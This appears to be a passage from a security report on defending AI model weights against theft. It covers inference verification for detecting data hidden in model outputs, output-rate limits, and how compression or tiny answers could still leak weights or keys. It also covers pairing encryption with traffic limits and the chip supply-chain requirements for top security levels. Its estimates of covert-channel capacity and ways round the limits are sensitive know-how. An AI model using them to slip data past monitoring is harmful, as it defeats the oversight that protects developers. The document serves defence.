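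Attackers can hide stolen data in a model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check for this. A language model uses random numbers to choose each word fragment. If those numbers are known in advance, a second server can repeat the calculation and check whether the first server chose the correct fragments. Small differences in rounding leave some doubt, so a careful attacker can still hide a little data.

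With a 30-billion-parameter model, the check reduced the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a 1 TB model on a server that sends out about 1 TB a day, this raises the time to steal the weights from one day to more than 200. The check requires a second server, preferably with different hardware and software. That server also needs the weights, so it has to be behind the same traffic limit.

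Compression weakens these limits. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that thieves could shrink weights 16- to 100-fold with little loss, which would shorten a 200-day theft to between 2 and 13 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* responds that text generally compresses better than weights, so a data centre can compress its answers and set a lower limit.

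No practical limit on output rate would prevent the theft of a key. A limit that made stealing 1 TB of weights take 1,000 years would still allow 253 bits per second, slightly more text than one person can read, so a 256-bit key could get out in about one second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models could answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the text for the user. Even if each answer contained only 10 bits, 26 answers could carry a 256-bit key.

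But a stolen key is worthless to someone who can't obtain the ciphertext. Encrypted weights are as large as the originals, so a traffic limit that stops the weights also stops a recording of their ciphertext. Compression doesn't help here, because ciphertext looks random and can't be compressed. Guards have to stop anyone from carrying the recording out. Encryption and traffic limits therefore cover for each other:

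| | The ciphertext stays inside | The attacker gets the ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| **The key stays secret** | The weights are safe | Encryption protects the weights |
| **The key leaks** | The traffic limit and the guards protect the weights | The attacker can read the weights |

Encrypted weights sometimes travel outside the guarded site. A customer who rents an accelerator may upload them over the internet, where others can record them. Thiergart and colleagues expect large transfers between sites to travel on encrypted storage devices, which someone could steal on the way. In both cases, an altered accelerator that leaks the transfer key would expose the weights to anyone who has the ciphertext. A second layer of encryption would protect them if another vendor's device removed it inside the guarded site, because the accelerator would never have the outer key.

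Traffic limits also don't protect prompts and answers, which are small enough to leak in plaintext despite the limits. They restrict legitimate work too. Thiergart and colleagues warn that training one model across several sites may become infeasible because the sites have to exchange so much data.

### What security guidance asks of chip suppliers

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal by Nevo, lists supply-chain attacks and breaches of hardware security among the methods that a leading AI company would have to withstand. Security Level 5 is the highest level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attackers as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

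Their draft sets these requirements for chips and their suppliers:

- Purchase contracts must specify the accelerator's security features, and buyers should raise them with the vendor before the design is final.
- Suppliers must pass security requirements on to their own subcontractors.
- Buyers should use several suppliers where possible and keep an inventory of them.
- Before accepting a delivery, buyers must test a sample of the accelerators. The tests check that the server can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.
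- Buyers should physically inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

These measures can catch counterfeits, added parts and badly built security features, but they would probably miss a well-made trojan. The altered accelerator imagined earlier would pass all three acceptance tests, and ordinary X-ray machines can't show its transistors.

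Elsewhere the draft relies on the vendor's assurances. It treats a key fused into the chip during manufacturing as the accelerator's "unforgeable identity", without requiring evidence that nobody copied the key. It also calls for accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which offers no protection if someone steals or misuses the manufacturer's signing key. The draft relies on chip companies to prevent tampering during manufacturing, although it acknowledges that an attacker at this stage could "install hardware backdoors that bypass all other security mechanisms".

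The US government has a Trusted Foundry programme for some of its own chips, but private companies can use it only as government contractors. Thiergart and colleagues suggest using it for some components if the government cooperates, but they leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. The traffic limits, shielding and guards they propose don't depend on the accelerator being trustworthy, so these measures cover some of the gaps left by the chip requirements.

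Better standards for the chips themselves are still in development. Rekhi, Goren and Guo report in *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards* that participants at a NIST workshop in January 2026 called for shared trust models based on evidence. According to the chip-security company Rambus, in August the US National Security Agency published a catalogue of deliberate threats to custom chips during design and manufacturing, and recommended practices for the first of its planned assurance levels. Two more reports in the series are to follow.
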